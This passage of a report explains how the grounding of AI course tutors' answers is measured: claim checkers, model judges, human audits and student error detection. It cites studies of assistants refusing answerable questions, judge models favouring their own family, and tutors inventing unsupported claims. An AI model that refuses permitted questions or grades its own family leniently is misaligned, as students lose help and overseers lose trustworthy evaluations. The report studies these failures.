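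The answer is the same in every row, so a developer comparing two versions of a tutor has to split both versions' answers into claims the same way. Even then, a tutor that writes many small, safe statements will score higher than one that makes the same error in a shorter answer.

Splitting a claim can also change its meaning. Claim A begins "If the null were true". A program that drops the "if" might split it into "The null is true" and "Data at least this extreme turn up 3 percent of the time". The lecturer said neither of these, so a fully supported sentence would produce two unsupported claims. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a possible remedy, checking each piece again alongside the full claim.

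### Entailment models and model judges

An entailment model is a classifier that takes a passage and a claim as input. It typically returns three probabilities: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. Some versions return only a probability of support, so a claim the passage contradicts can look the same as one it neither supports nor contradicts. These models are usually small and fast, but many can take in only a limited amount of text. A program then has to split a long source into windows and keep the best result, which fails when the evidence for one claim is spread over two windows.

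A model judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions, the claims, the passages and a definition of support. It returns a verdict on each claim, often with a short explanation. A judge can combine information from several passages. In *The Semantic Illusion*, one raised far fewer false alarms than similarity scores did. But a judge's verdicts depend heavily on its instructions, as Valjakka and colleagues found when they changed the rule GPT-5.4 had to apply.

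Ragas is an open-source toolkit that uses a model judge to calculate a support rate, which it calls "faithfulness". Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, describe two calls to a language model:

1. The model receives the question and the answer, and returns a list of statements.
2. The model receives the retrieved passages and the statements, and returns a brief explanation and a Yes or No for each statement.

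The score is the number of Yes verdicts divided by the number of statements. There is no separate verdict for contradictions. The toolkit's documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, gives the example of an answer that has Einstein born in Germany on 20 March 1879, when the date in the source is 14 March. The source supports the place but not the date, so the score is 0.5. Developers can also replace the second call with a small free classifier from the company Vectara.

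To test the measure, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the relevant text and once from memory, and two people chose the answer that was more faithful to the page. Ragas scores matched their choice 95 percent of the time. When ChatGPT simply rated each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings matched only 72 percent of the time, so checking separate statements helped. But the comparison was easy, because the events happened after the model's training ended and its answers from memory must often have been guesses. The test doesn't show how often Ragas is right about a single claim, or whether a tutor that scores 0.97 is better than one that scores 0.92.

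Later comparisons with human judgments are mixed. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers for support. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and at 0.83 with those from Ragas, which used GPT-5.1 as its judge. *ragR* (2026), which rebuilds the Ragas measures for the programming language R, also reports general agreement with two human annotators, but larger differences in identifying unsupported statements, the main purpose of a grounding check.

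A low Ragas score also doesn't show what went wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a test on 500 questions in which the support rate fell by 19.3 percentage points when the researchers replaced the top retrieved document and by 15.9 points when a weaker model wrote the answers. A developer who sees such a drop has to inspect the retrieved passages to find out whether the search or the language model caused it.

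### The Moodle tutor's score of 0.97

*From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding*, by Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues (2026), describes a tutor that plugs into Moodle, a widely used platform for course websites. In their summary, they promise "hallucination-free education" and cite Ragas support rates of up to 0.97. That figure is for science and technology subjects, and the humanities averaged 0.98.

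Ostrowska and colleagues don't report how many answers they tested, so readers can't tell how much chance could have affected these figures. They also don't name the judge. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the tutor's answers, and if it also judged them, it may have been lenient.

The scores also come from the settings that worked best. For science and technology, these were passages of 512 characters and a temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). The humanities did better with 1,000 characters and 0.1. Ostrowska and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of questions for the final measurement, so the scores may be too high. They also compared the tutor's three modes, which give quick factual answers, guide students with questions, and coach them for exams. Quick factual answers had the highest support rate, 0.92. They don't explain why this is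 lower than 0.97 or give the rates for the other two modes.

None of these figures shows that a tutor is "hallucination-free". Suppose a tutor gives 100 answers with ten claims each. A support rate of 0.97 means that 30 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported, and these could be in as few as three answers or as many as 30. At 0.92, 80 claims are unsupported, in anywhere from 8 to 80 answers. Even a perfect score would mean only that the judge found support for every claim.

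Eighteen people, mostly students, tried the tutor and rated its resistance to hallucination 4.44 out of 5 on average. That rating reflects the errors they noticed. Ostrowska and colleagues list grounded systems "fully free from hallucination" as a subject for further research.

### A rubric that allows elaboration

Good teachers add examples that aren't in the textbook, and a strict support rate counts these against a tutor. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTutor*, use a more permissive measure for a tutor they built at the University of Hong Kong. A model judge gives each reply a score from 1 to 5 for "source faithfulness", after considering four things:

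- **Facts:** whether the tutor's claims agree with the source.
- **Terms:** whether it uses the source's definitions and framing.
- **Use of the source:** whether the reply draws on specific content from it.
- **Attribution:** whether the reply credits the source, in words or with a citation.

Under the rubric, the judge should not penalise analogies, worked examples or applications that go beyond the source, unless they distort it. A reply scores 5 only if it does well on all four criteria, and 1 if its core claims are wrong or conflict with the source.

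Suppose the statistics tutor gives claim A, cites 12:40, and then compares a 3 percent p-value with a coin that lands heads five times in a row. Ragas would probably count the comparison as unsupported and give the answer 0.5. DeepTutor's rubric could give the same answer a 5. Claim C might also go unpenalized as background, while B should lose marks because it conflicts with the lecture. The rubric suits a tutor that is allowed to elaborate, but an instructor can't tell from the score how much of an answer came from outside the course.

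Zhao and colleagues compared DeepTutor with simpler tutors on 270 tasks drawn from textbooks and research papers. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the students and powered all the tutors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different company, scored every conversation three times. DeepTutor averaged 3.36 for source faithfulness and the simplest tutor 3.22. The gap was much larger for vividness of presentation, where they scored 4.81 and 3.89. DeepTutor still scored 3.11 for source faithfulness with the component that supplies course material switched off. The textbooks are freely available online, so Gemini had probably learned much of their content in training. Source faithfulness was lowest on the research papers, at 2.87.

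A score of 3.36 is hard to interpret because it measures both whether the tutor's claims match the source and whether the tutor cites it. A tutor could get this score by making false claims or by making correct ones without citing anything.

The researchers also asked ten students to compare DeepTutor with the simplest tutor in 45 of the sessions, without knowing which was which. Across the ten qualities in the full rubric, the students' preferences correlated with the judge's at 0.82. The students and the judge therefore broadly agreed on where DeepTutor's advantage was largest, but this doesn't establish that the judge was right about whether any particular reply was faithful to its source.

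### Measuring a checker against people

The best way to interpret a support rate is to find out how often the checker is wrong. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does the Citation Matter?*, a study of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. They sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and checked the cited statements with HallOumi, an open-source classifier that compares a statement with a source and returns a verdict and a confidence score.

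HallOumi can't process a long web page at once, so the researchers divided each page into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens. A sentence passed if, for at least one window, HallOumi put the probability of support at 0.5 or higher. A statement, which could be a whole paragraph or bullet point, passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. This rule is generous, since a bullet point that contained claims A and B as separate sentences would count as supported.

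People then judged 100 of the statements themselves:

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| **People: supported** | 51 | 16 |
| **People: not supported** | 3 | 30 |

HallOumi agreed with the people on 81 statements. Some agreement would occur by chance, and a measure called Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

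People marked 67 percent of the statements as supported, and HallOumi marked 54 percent. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on 0.67 × 0.54 + 0.33 × 0.46 = 0.514 of the statements. They actually agreed on 0.81, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.514)/(1 − 0.514) = 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table also gives HallOumi's detection rate, 30/33 or 91 percent, and its false alarm rate, 16/67 or 24 percent. It rarely missed an unsupported statement but often flagged a supported one, so its raw support rate is too low. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this. If d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

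true support rate = (measured support rate − (1 − d)) / (d − f)

HallOumi classified 47.1 percent of the 12,175 cited statements it could check as supported. Correcting for HallOumi's error rates gives (0.471 − 0.091)/(0.909 − 0.239) = 0.567, or 56.7 percent. Because those rates were estimated from only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 69 percent.

The two human coders may also have made mistakes. One judged 60 statements and the other judged the remaining 40, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed.

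The same correction works when a model judges a course tutor's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that an imperfect judge's raw scores are generally biased, and estimates the judge's error rates from a sample labelled by people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. A developer comparing two versions of a tutor should therefore have people label some answers from each.

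The questions and the checker can change the result considerably. Agnoli and colleagues mention another study of AI Overviews that found only 11 percent of claims unsupported. Its questions were simpler, and its checker was the language model Grok 4.1 Fast.

The share of supported statements was also a poor guide to an overview's medical accuracy. It had almost no correlation (0.01) with the grades GPT-4.1 gave the overviews using physicians' criteria. A course tutor answers from a smaller and more carefully chosen collection than the web, so the link between support and accuracy may be stronger there.

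### What detectors miss

The HallOumi results cover one checker and one kind of text. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared seven detectors on 6,461 texts, mostly written by language models, in which people marked the exact words that were unsupported or wrong. The texts include summaries, translations, biographies and answers to questions. Answering from a given passage is the task closest to a course tutor's.

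The table shows how well five of the detectors found sentences with errors, measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. AlignScore, like MiniCheck, is a model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

| Detector | Answers from a given passage | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.61 | 0.69 |
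| AlignScore | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The top two were trained on examples from RAGTruth, which also supplied all the test answers in the middle column, so their scores there may overstate how well they would work for a tutor. On summaries from a different collection, the Llama model's score dropped to 0.57, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.89. Lecture transcripts differ from all of these datasets, so the average in the last column is probably a safer guide.

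Every model that Huang and Lane tested as a judge did better when it reasoned before answering. When they scored the exact words instead of whole sentences, reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's average from 0.43 to 0.50 and that of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 0.30 to 0.44.

With reasoning, GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 marked errors, or 75 percent. Huang and Lane had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, sort the 2,524 misses:

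| Reason for the miss | Share |
|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If GPT-5.4's judgments of the labels were correct, only about 900 of the misses were real and the detection rate was closer to 89 percent. But one OpenAI model was deciding which of another's misses to discount, and Huang and Lane did not check its decisions by hand. They also sorted only the misses, although some of the errors GPT-5-mini found may have been mislabeled too.

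The remaining categories include errors like the dropped attribution in the minimum-wage example and the invented recommendation in claim D. These errors are easy to make when explaining a lecture, and a reader who already believes a statement has little reason to check it.

### Evidence that exists only on a slide

A check against the transcript misses anything the lecturer showed but didn't say. If the statistics lecturer showed a slide reading "Fisher, 1925: 5 percent threshold" without mentioning it, the course would support claim C, but the check would still flag it. Also, if a tutor says a curve on a slide rises when it actually falls, the transcript may contain nothing to contradict it. Adding the slides' text to the evidence would solve the first problem, but the second requires a model that can interpret images.

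*PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested whether models can judge answers against very long videos. It used about 100 hours of YouTube videos in each of seven categories, including education. For each question, a model wrote a correct answer and four worse ones with visual errors, such as a wrong colour, gesture or on-screen graphic. Other models checked that the errors couldn't be detected from the transcript alone. A judge model then had to pick the better answer in each of 630 pairs, so guessing would score 50 percent.

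The best judge overall, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right 75.4 percent of the time. People agreed with the intended choice in 93.0 percent of a sample of 152 pairs. On the education videos, Qwen 3.8 Max did best with 76 percent, and Gemini scored 68 percent. Three models trained specifically as judges did no better than about chance. Removing either the video frames or the transcript typically lowered a judge's accuracy by 2 to 7 points.

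These judges had to search the whole collection for evidence, and that search was much of the difficulty. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61 percent, the search missed the relevant moment. In another 15 percent, it found the right half-minute, but the sampled frames didn't show the decisive detail. The judge misread a visible detail in only about 6 percent.

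A course tutor's citation tells the judge where to look, which should remove much of this difficulty, though perhaps not all of it. When Islam and Song narrowed the search to the two relevant segments, about an hour of video in total, Qwen 3.7 Flash improved only from 67.5 to 73.6 percent. But a tutor usually cites only half a minute, and a judge could examine many more frames from so short a clip. The test also includes only questions that depend on visual details, so the scores would probably be higher for a typical lecture. None of this matters much for a claim like B, which the lecturer denies aloud.

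### Judges that favour their own family

A model that writes a plausible false statement may also rate it as plausible when used as a judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges preferred their own answers or those from models that were in the same family or behaved similarly. Some of this preference may be justified, since models in the judge's family can write better answers. Researchers have used tasks with checkable solutions to separate bias from differences in quality.

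Much of that research concerns which of two answers a judge chooses. Deciding whether a transcript supports a claim depends less on taste, so the bias may be smaller there, though the studies also include judges that mark answers against a rubric. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from another company, as Zhao and colleagues did with DeepTutor. Islam and Song took the same precaution when they had models check each other's questions and answers. This doesn't protect against errors that many models share, such as the common misreading of p-values in claim B. A developer can find out how often the judge accepts such errors only by comparing its verdicts with people's.

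### Human audit

In a human audit, people check a sample of the tutor's answers against the course. They need to know the subject well enough to recognise a misreading, and they should watch the cited moment in the video instead of relying on the transcript. The best sample is a random selection of answers to real student questions.

Two raters should label the same claims without seeing each other's verdicts. Their disagreements show where the definition of support is unclear, for instance whether a tutor's analogy counts. The raters can then settle these cases together. Percent agreement can be misleading if nearly all the claims are supported. Suppose two raters each mark 3 of 100 claims as unsupported, but choose different ones. They agree on 94 percent of the claims but not on which ones are unsupported, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is slightly below zero.

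A clean result from a small sample also proves less than it seems to. If a tutor gives unsupported answers at a rate p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a tutor gives unsupported answers 3 percent of the time, the chance that a 100-answer audit finds none is 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048, or about 1 in 20. By the usual 95 percent standard, an audit that finds none can't rule out a rate of about 3 percent. In a course with 1,889 queries, like the one at Trinity, that rate would produce about 57 unsupported answers.

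If raters check n answers and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 answers without an error. If the raters find two unsupported answers in 100, the limit is about 6 percent. The calculation assumes that the raters catch every error and that each answer is drawn independently at random. One hundred claims from ten answers provide less information than one hundred claims from different answers, because errors often occur together in the same answer.

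An audit can measure an automatic check as well as the tutor, but only if the raters also examine answers that the check passed. Suppose a check flags 100 of 1,000 answers. The raters examine 50 of the flagged answers and find 30 unsupported, which suggests about 60 among all 100. They also examine 50 of the 900 that passed and find one unsupported, which suggests about 18 among all 900. The check therefore caught an estimated 60 of the 78 unsupported answers, or 77 percent.

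That estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on one answer. Finding 1 error in 50 is compatible with about 1 to 95 unsupported answers among the 900, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 39 to 98 percent. When a check passes most answers, the raters should therefore spend much of their time on the answers it passed.

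## What the tutor does when the lectures do not support an answer

When a check flags a claim, the tutor still has to reply to the student. It can refuse to answer, search the rest of the course, rewrite the answer without the claim, label the claim as general knowledge, or pass the question to the instructor.

The table shows each response applied to claim C, the true statement about Fisher that isn't in the invented lecture. Suppose a student asks what p = 0.03 means, and the tutor's draft gives the lecturer's definition (claim A) followed by C.

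| Response | What the student sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "The course doesn't cover this." | She loses claim A, which the lecture supports. |
| Search more widely | A, and C with a link if another lecture supports it | The search finds a lecture on Fisher's exact test, a different topic, and the tutor cites that. |
| Rewrite | A alone | The new draft drops something useful or adds another unsupported claim. |
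| Label | A with a link, then C marked as general knowledge | She overlooks the label, or the labelled claim is false. |
| Pass to the instructor | A note that the instructor will reply | She waits for a historical detail that she didn't ask about. |

The best response also depends on why the claim failed. Deleting C does little harm. But if the student asked whether p = 0.03 means a 3 percent chance that the null is true, deleting B would leave her question unanswered. The tutor should replace B with the lecturer's denial at 12:40. To do this, it needs a check that distinguishes claims the lectures contradict from claims they don't mention.

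### Refusing

*BLADE* (2026) describes a course tutor that is prompted to use only the retrieved course materials and to say when they don't contain enough evidence. A failed search doesn't prove that the course omits something, so the tutor should say "I couldn't find this in the lectures" rather than "The course doesn't cover this", which would be false if the search missed the right passage.

A tutor can also ask the student to rephrase. In *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026) tested rules that had to recognise the question type and the concept before the tutor retrieved anything. The rules alone declined 133 of 195 real questions from 24 students, and only 37 of those 133 were out of scope or social messages. They recognised just 9 percent of requests for an explanation, the most common type, although Brisson and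 colleagues consider many of these too vague to answer without clarification. In their full design, a language model takes over when the rules fail.

People may dislike a refusal more than a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 American adults to rate 18 prepared replies each. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The participants were not preparing for an exam, and the refusals offered no other help, whereas a course tutor can link to the most relevant lecture.

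Students can react differently when a chatbot refuses a request. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes one who rewrote the request and got useful help, and another who insulted the chatbot and left.

### Searching again

A second search makes sense if the first was in the wrong place. Shapiro and Lindemann explain that CourseChat, for example, can widen its search from one module to the whole course before it reports that the lectures don't support an answer. But more searching can make a model less likely to decline to answer.

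*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could use their own knowledge and search wiki pages as they stood in March 2025, but 300 of the questions were about things the wiki covered only later. On these 300, the models acknowledged lacking the answer 56.4 percent of the time on average after a single search, and 46.4 percent when they could request up to two more searches. Accuracy on the other 700 questions barely changed, from 68.5 to 69.3 percent.

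One question was about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI open-weight model, correctly declined after one search. After further searches, it found a page about Magma Cubes and answered as if the two were the same. Models also declined less often when they retrieved ten passages instead of five, so the extra text may partly explain why it answered. A tutor that searches again should therefore repeat its claim check.

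### Rewriting or asking the instructor

Rewriting an answer keeps the part that is supported. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) recommends revising a reply over refusing to answer, because students who meet too many refusals may go back to chatbots without safeguards. In EduWild, Liu and colleagues' prompt for unsupported claims similarly instructs the model to give whatever help the evidence supports.

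Passing the question to an instructor brings in someone who knows the course, but it takes time and doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *Closing the Loop* (Phung and Singla, 2025), 82 students in a data science course could request an instructor's help when an AI hint fell short. Students rated 146 of 673 hints (22 percent) unhelpful. About half of the instructors' replies were wrong or insufficient. The questions that reached instructors were probably harder than average, since the AI had already failed to help.

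Instructors can also review answers that students have already received. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes an assistant for a calculus forum that answered 75.3 percent of 150 test questions correctly. The 105 students surveyed valued answers that matched the course materials but still relied on the instructor's verification before trusting them.

### EduGuard's pipeline

*EduGuard* combines rewriting with refusal:

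1. The programming tutor classifies the question, retrieves five passages and picks a type of reply, such as an explanation or a hint.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, writes a draft.
3. A program splits the draft into claims and retrieves three passages for each.
4. An entailment model scores each claim against its passages.
5. If no more than 20 percent of the claims lack support and the draft doesn't give away an assignment's solution, the student receives it.
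6. Otherwise the model rewrites the draft once, using the results of the check. If the second draft also fails, the student gets a refusal with guidance.

When a student asked which question would be on the quiz, for example, the tutor offered practice objectives instead of a prediction.

The p-value answer with claims A to D would fail step 5 because three of its four claims lack support. But if an answer contained claim B and four supported claims, exactly 20 percent of its claims would be unsupported, so it would pass and the student would see B without a warning. Claim C could reach the student in the same way, without a label.

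A lower limit catches more of these claims, but it also interferes with more good answers:

| Unsupported claims allowed | Hallucination rate | Good answers needlessly rewritten or refused | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

The paper calls the third column "over-refusal", but the column also includes needless rewrites, which a student might notice only as a delay. The number of actual refusals is therefore unknown.

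These figures come from 600 questions that instructors and teaching assistants wrote for the test. Without the check, the hallucination rate was 10.0 percent instead of 4.9. On 150 questions from public forums, the full system's rate was 6.8 percent. The way the paper counts hallucinations is unclear. By its formulas, the support rate and the hallucination rate should add up to 100 percent, but the reported rates of 89.4 and 4.9 percent add up to 94.3.

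In a controlled pilot, ten undergraduates each used *EduGuard* for one programming task. The pilot measured learning and reliance on the tutor, but not how students reacted to refusals. The paper reports no use in a real class.

### How often assistants decline at the wrong time

An assistant can fail by answering when its documents lack the answer, or by declining when they contain it. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured both errors by altering texts. Some changes made a question unanswerable, for instance by adding a contradiction, while others added a slight uncertainty that a good model should resolve. With a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60 percent of those it should have answered. The slight changes tested whether models refuse too readily, so GPT-4o would probably refuse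 fewer ordinary questions.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, compared commercial services from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. They gave each service the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 questions, three times each. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. Google's service gave an answer in 53 of its 54 attempts at these. Of those answers, 33 were correct but unsupported, like claim C.

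The service that answered the fewest of these questions comes from CustomGPT.ai, which employs do Rosario and colleagues. Eighteen questions are too few to distinguish its result from that of OpenAI's service, and it also declined more answerable questions than any other service. The comparison was also uneven because only the OpenAI and Google services received an explicit instruction to decline.

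The next table compares the two kinds of error. The commercial services' figures in the last column are calculated from their published overall rates.

| Source | Assistant | Didn't decline when the answer was missing | Declined when the answer was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4% | Over 60% |
| Do Rosario and colleagues | CustomGPT.ai | 17% | 10% |
| Do Rosario and colleagues | OpenAI | 22% | 2% |
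| Do Rosario and colleagues | Google | 98% | 0.2% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 12% | 21% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 17% | 4% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Qwen3-Next 80B | 87% | 1% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Average of 40 model set-ups | 44% | 3% |

The tests differ too much for a ranking across studies. In the Minecraft test, Gemma declined most unanswerable questions without refusing many answerable ones. Larger and newer models were not reliably better at declining. Training one small model specifically to decline raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 35.7 percent to 89.3 percent, but it then attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones.

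Thakur and colleagues also count it as an error when a model denies that something exists just because its documents don't mention it. When asked about copper horse armor, a later addition to the game, one model replied that it wasn't a recognised item and would give no protection. A course tutor could make the same mistake about an exam in week 13 that the instructor announced after the last update. Telling students that there is no exam that week could do far more harm than saying that it can't find one.

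### Material from outside the course

Developers disagree about whether a tutor should use general knowledge at all. A tutor that uses only the lectures is easier to check and keeps to the lecturer's definitions and notation, which students will probably need in the exam.

A tutor that answers only from the lectures can refuse many questions if its search is poor. In a separate test, Thakur and colleagues gave models one passage per question and told them to answer only from it. The models declined 93 to 99 percent of the unanswerable questions, but also 33 to 78 percent of the answerable ones. When the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5 to 19 percent of the answerable ones. The passage they were given was the one the question was based on only 46 percent of the time, so many of the refusals under the strict prompt were correct, and a better search would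 have prevented some of them.

A less strict tutor can add to the lectures, for example by comparing a p-value to a run of coin tosses or explaining a prerequisite the lecturer assumed everyone knew. DeepTutor's rubric allows such additions as long as they don't distort the source. *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025) describes an assistant, Ask ME, that goes further and answers from the model's own knowledge whenever a question doesn't match the course content.

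Outside knowledge can also help a tutor correct a lecturer's slip. A tutor restricted to the lectures would repeat the slip, such as a missing "not" in a warning about p-values, and cite the lecture accurately. A tutor that uses outside knowledge could point out the mistake, but it could also contradict a lecturer who was right, for instance by replacing a correct account of lift with the false equal-time explanation. When the model's knowledge conflicts with a lecture, it is safer for the tutor to show the lecturer's statement, mention the conflict and ask the instructor to settle it.

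Outside material can be false even if the tutor labels it, and checking it against the lectures can't show whether it's true. Claim B would still mislead a student if the tutor marked it "general knowledge". The label is also unsuitable for claims like D, because what this lecturer recommended isn't general knowledge.

The choice can differ from claim to claim. The prompt from Liu and colleagues separates facts visible in the supplied material, general knowledge, and claims about a source that the model can't verify. A tutor could use this distinction to allow labelled analogies and background, including C, while taking deadlines, course rules and reports of the lecturer's views only from the course. This would keep most of the benefits of a looser tutor while ruling out the made-up claims that students are least able to check.

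### Matching the check to the response

Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain an unsupported claim. The table compares two checks using the error rates that Sinha measured on HaluEval.

| | Model judge | Two entailment models |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 67% | 93% |
| False alarm rate | 7% | 57% |
| Unsupported answers flagged | 67 | 93 |
| Supported answers flagged | 63 | 513 |
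| All flagged answers | 130 | 606 |
| Unsupported answers missed | 33 | 7 |

The entailment models catch 26 more unsupported answers but raise 450 more false alarms. If a missed answer does harm m and a false alarm does harm f, they are the better choice when

26 × m > 450 × f

or when a miss is more than about 17 times as harmful as a false alarm. What a false alarm costs depends on what the tutor does next.

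If the tutor silently rewrites answers, the entailment models may well be the better choice, because a needless rewrite takes a few seconds and perhaps loses a useful detail. But rewriting can introduce errors, and if it made more than 26 of the 450 extra supported answers (about 6 percent) unsupported, it would cancel the benefit.

If the tutor put a warning on each answer that a checker flagged, about half of the judge's warnings would be right, compared with 15 percent of the entailment models'. The entailment models would put warnings on 606 of the 1,000 answers, and students might soon stop paying attention to them. A warning also leaves the unsupported claim on the screen. If students ignored half of the warnings, the entailment models' 26 extra catches would count as only 13, and a miss would have to be about 35 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify using those models instead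 of the judge.

The entailment models would withhold 513 of the 900 supported answers, and the judge would withhold 63. The judge is clearly better for most questions. It might not be for exam dates, because a student who gets a refusal can look up the date, while one who trusts a wrong date may miss the exam.

As a tutor improves, a smaller share of the judge's flags is correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were unsupported, the judge would flag about 13 of them along with 69 supported ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

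A developer could use the entailment models to trigger a rewrite and the judge to decide whether to refuse the second draft. If the judge's false alarm rate stayed at 7 percent, about 36 of the 513 needlessly rewritten answers would end in a refusal. Using the entailment models for both steps, as *EduGuard* does with its single check, would lead to about 292 refusals at the same error rates. Both figures assume that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, but a paraphrase or analogy that causes one false alarm could easily cause another.

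## Whether students notice errors, open the evidence and learn

No automatic check catches every unsupported claim, and some tutors have no check. A claim that gets through may still do little harm if the student recognises it as wrong, or opens the cited moment in the lecture and hears something different. Most experiments on this took place outside real courses, and in the most realistic experiments people seldom caught the errors.

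### Noticing errors while learning

One experiment comes close to the invented p-value example. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The main numbers are in a Stevens Institute of Technology press release about the study, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines whenever they liked. A button under every response let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

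On average, a learner had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent in a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

The 15 percent may understate how many people noticed, since some could have spotted an error and not clicked, but the practice scores suggest that most did not spot it. Li and colleagues designed each error to be relevant to the topic at hand. A real tutor's mistakes will often concern something less central, so the typical mistake may do less damage. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning that people were not assigned to groups entirely at random. The researchers used statistical methods to try to isolate the effect of the errors, but other differences between the groups could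 explain part of the gap.

The learners had plenty of evidence at hand. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which works badly for beginners. A student who already thinks a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true would see no reason to check claim B. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

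Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores more among women and among people who knew less about the subject. Li suggests that instructors might withhold such a chatbot while students are first learning a concept and introduce it when they are preparing for a test.

A report button can still help the instructor. Suppose a tutor gives the same wrong explanation to 20 students, and each independently has a 15 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is

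1 − 0.85²⁰ = 0.96

Most of the 20 students would still be misled, but the instructor would probably hear about the error and could correct it for the whole class. In a course that offers no bonus, the instructor would presumably be less likely to hear about it, and an error that only one student sees would usually go unreported.

Students do much better when someone asks them to look for mistakes. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics problems, each with a solution written by GPT-5.1. Two of the solutions were wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgments (a 92 percent detection rate) and the correct ones in 16 of 76 (a 21 percent false alarm rate). (One sentence in the paper's results section mistakenly says the students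 were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones.) HallOumi, the open-source classifier, had similar rates on Google's health summaries, although the tasks have little in common.

This was easier than spotting errors while using a tutor because the students were taking or had taken a course in the subject, knew their job was to judge, and saw solutions that were wrong half the time. A tutor's answers are mostly right, and students read them to learn. If the same rates held for 1,000 answers of which 100 were wrong, students would reject 92 wrong answers and about 190 correct ones.

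The two studies also had different results on experience with AI. In the statistics study, people who had used chatbots less were worse at reporting errors, but Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more often were less accurate at judging the solutions. Their correlation (−0.36) is weak evidence because it comes from only 38 students and four questions, and frequent use may be associated with other traits that matter more.

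### Wrong feedback that did not prevent learning

A randomized trial of maths feedback seems to contradict the statistics study's finding of harm. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues published the trial in 2025 and summarise it in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They assigned 252 learners to four groups, and everyone worked on twelve maths problems on a tutoring platform. One group got no feedback. The other three got feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the cases. The researchers measured learning gain as the improvement on the same test questions, answered before and after the problems.

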